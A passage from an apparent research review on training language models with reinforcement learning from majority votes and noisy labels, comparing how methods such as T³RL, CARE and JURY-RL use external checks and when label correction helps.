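Yang and colleagues reverse the usual roles by using the policy's votes to correct the outside labels. After an initial phase, their method replaces a label with the majority answer if that answer's share of the rollouts has been rising and it has won the vote more often than any other answer so far. With half the labels wrong and inactive, this raised the average from 36.1% to 44.9%.

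In ordinary vote training, a growing majority is a poor sign of correctness because the training rewards whichever answer is in the majority. It is more informative here because an answer that differs from the label earns no reward until it replaces the label, so its growing share must come from what the policy has learned on other problems. However, the supporting theorem assumes that the correct answer starts out more probable than the wrong label and that updates from correctly labelled problems help with the mislabelled ones. If the label is right and the policy has learned a systematic error, the same rule can replace the correct label with a wrong answer. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes a stricter version that also compares the candidate answer with the current label and replaces the label only if the candidate passes a fixed reliability threshold and leads by a set margin.

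### Conditions for a useful check

Independence from the policy matters because errors the policy is already likely to make are the easiest to reinforce. Zhu and Kang's wrong labels were not independent of the policy, even though they were in an answer key. Programs written by the policy were partly independent because an interpreter ran them. The random numbers were independent too, but they were no use because they were not accurate.

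The results seem to conflict most on how accurate a check has to be. Checks that were right only 25% of the time improved T³RL, yet making 10% of an answer key wrong reduced accuracy in Zhu and Kang's experiment. The two experiments had different starting points. T³RL used the checks to adjust votes that were often wrong, and the votes could still outweigh them. Zhu and Kang replaced correct labels with wrong ones, and the reward for those questions depended entirely on the wrong labels. A check helps if it is more accurate than the signal it displaces, and a less reliable check should have less weight.

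CARE checks problems where the majority answer is probably wrong and a minority answer is correct, JURY-RL checks the leading answer to each problem, and T³RL checks every rollout. No experiment has compared these choices with the same amount of checking. Using the corrective advantage gap to choose what to check has the most direct support, but it made no difference to the smallest model on mathematics until CARE also discarded the doubtful votes.

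There is also no agreement on how often to check. True labels for a fifth of the problems were nearly enough for an 8-billion-parameter model but too few for a smaller one, which fits the calculation that weaker policies need more checking. All the training experiments used problems with short or formally checkable answers. For an essay or a medical opinion, the first difficulty would be finding a check that is both independent and accurate.
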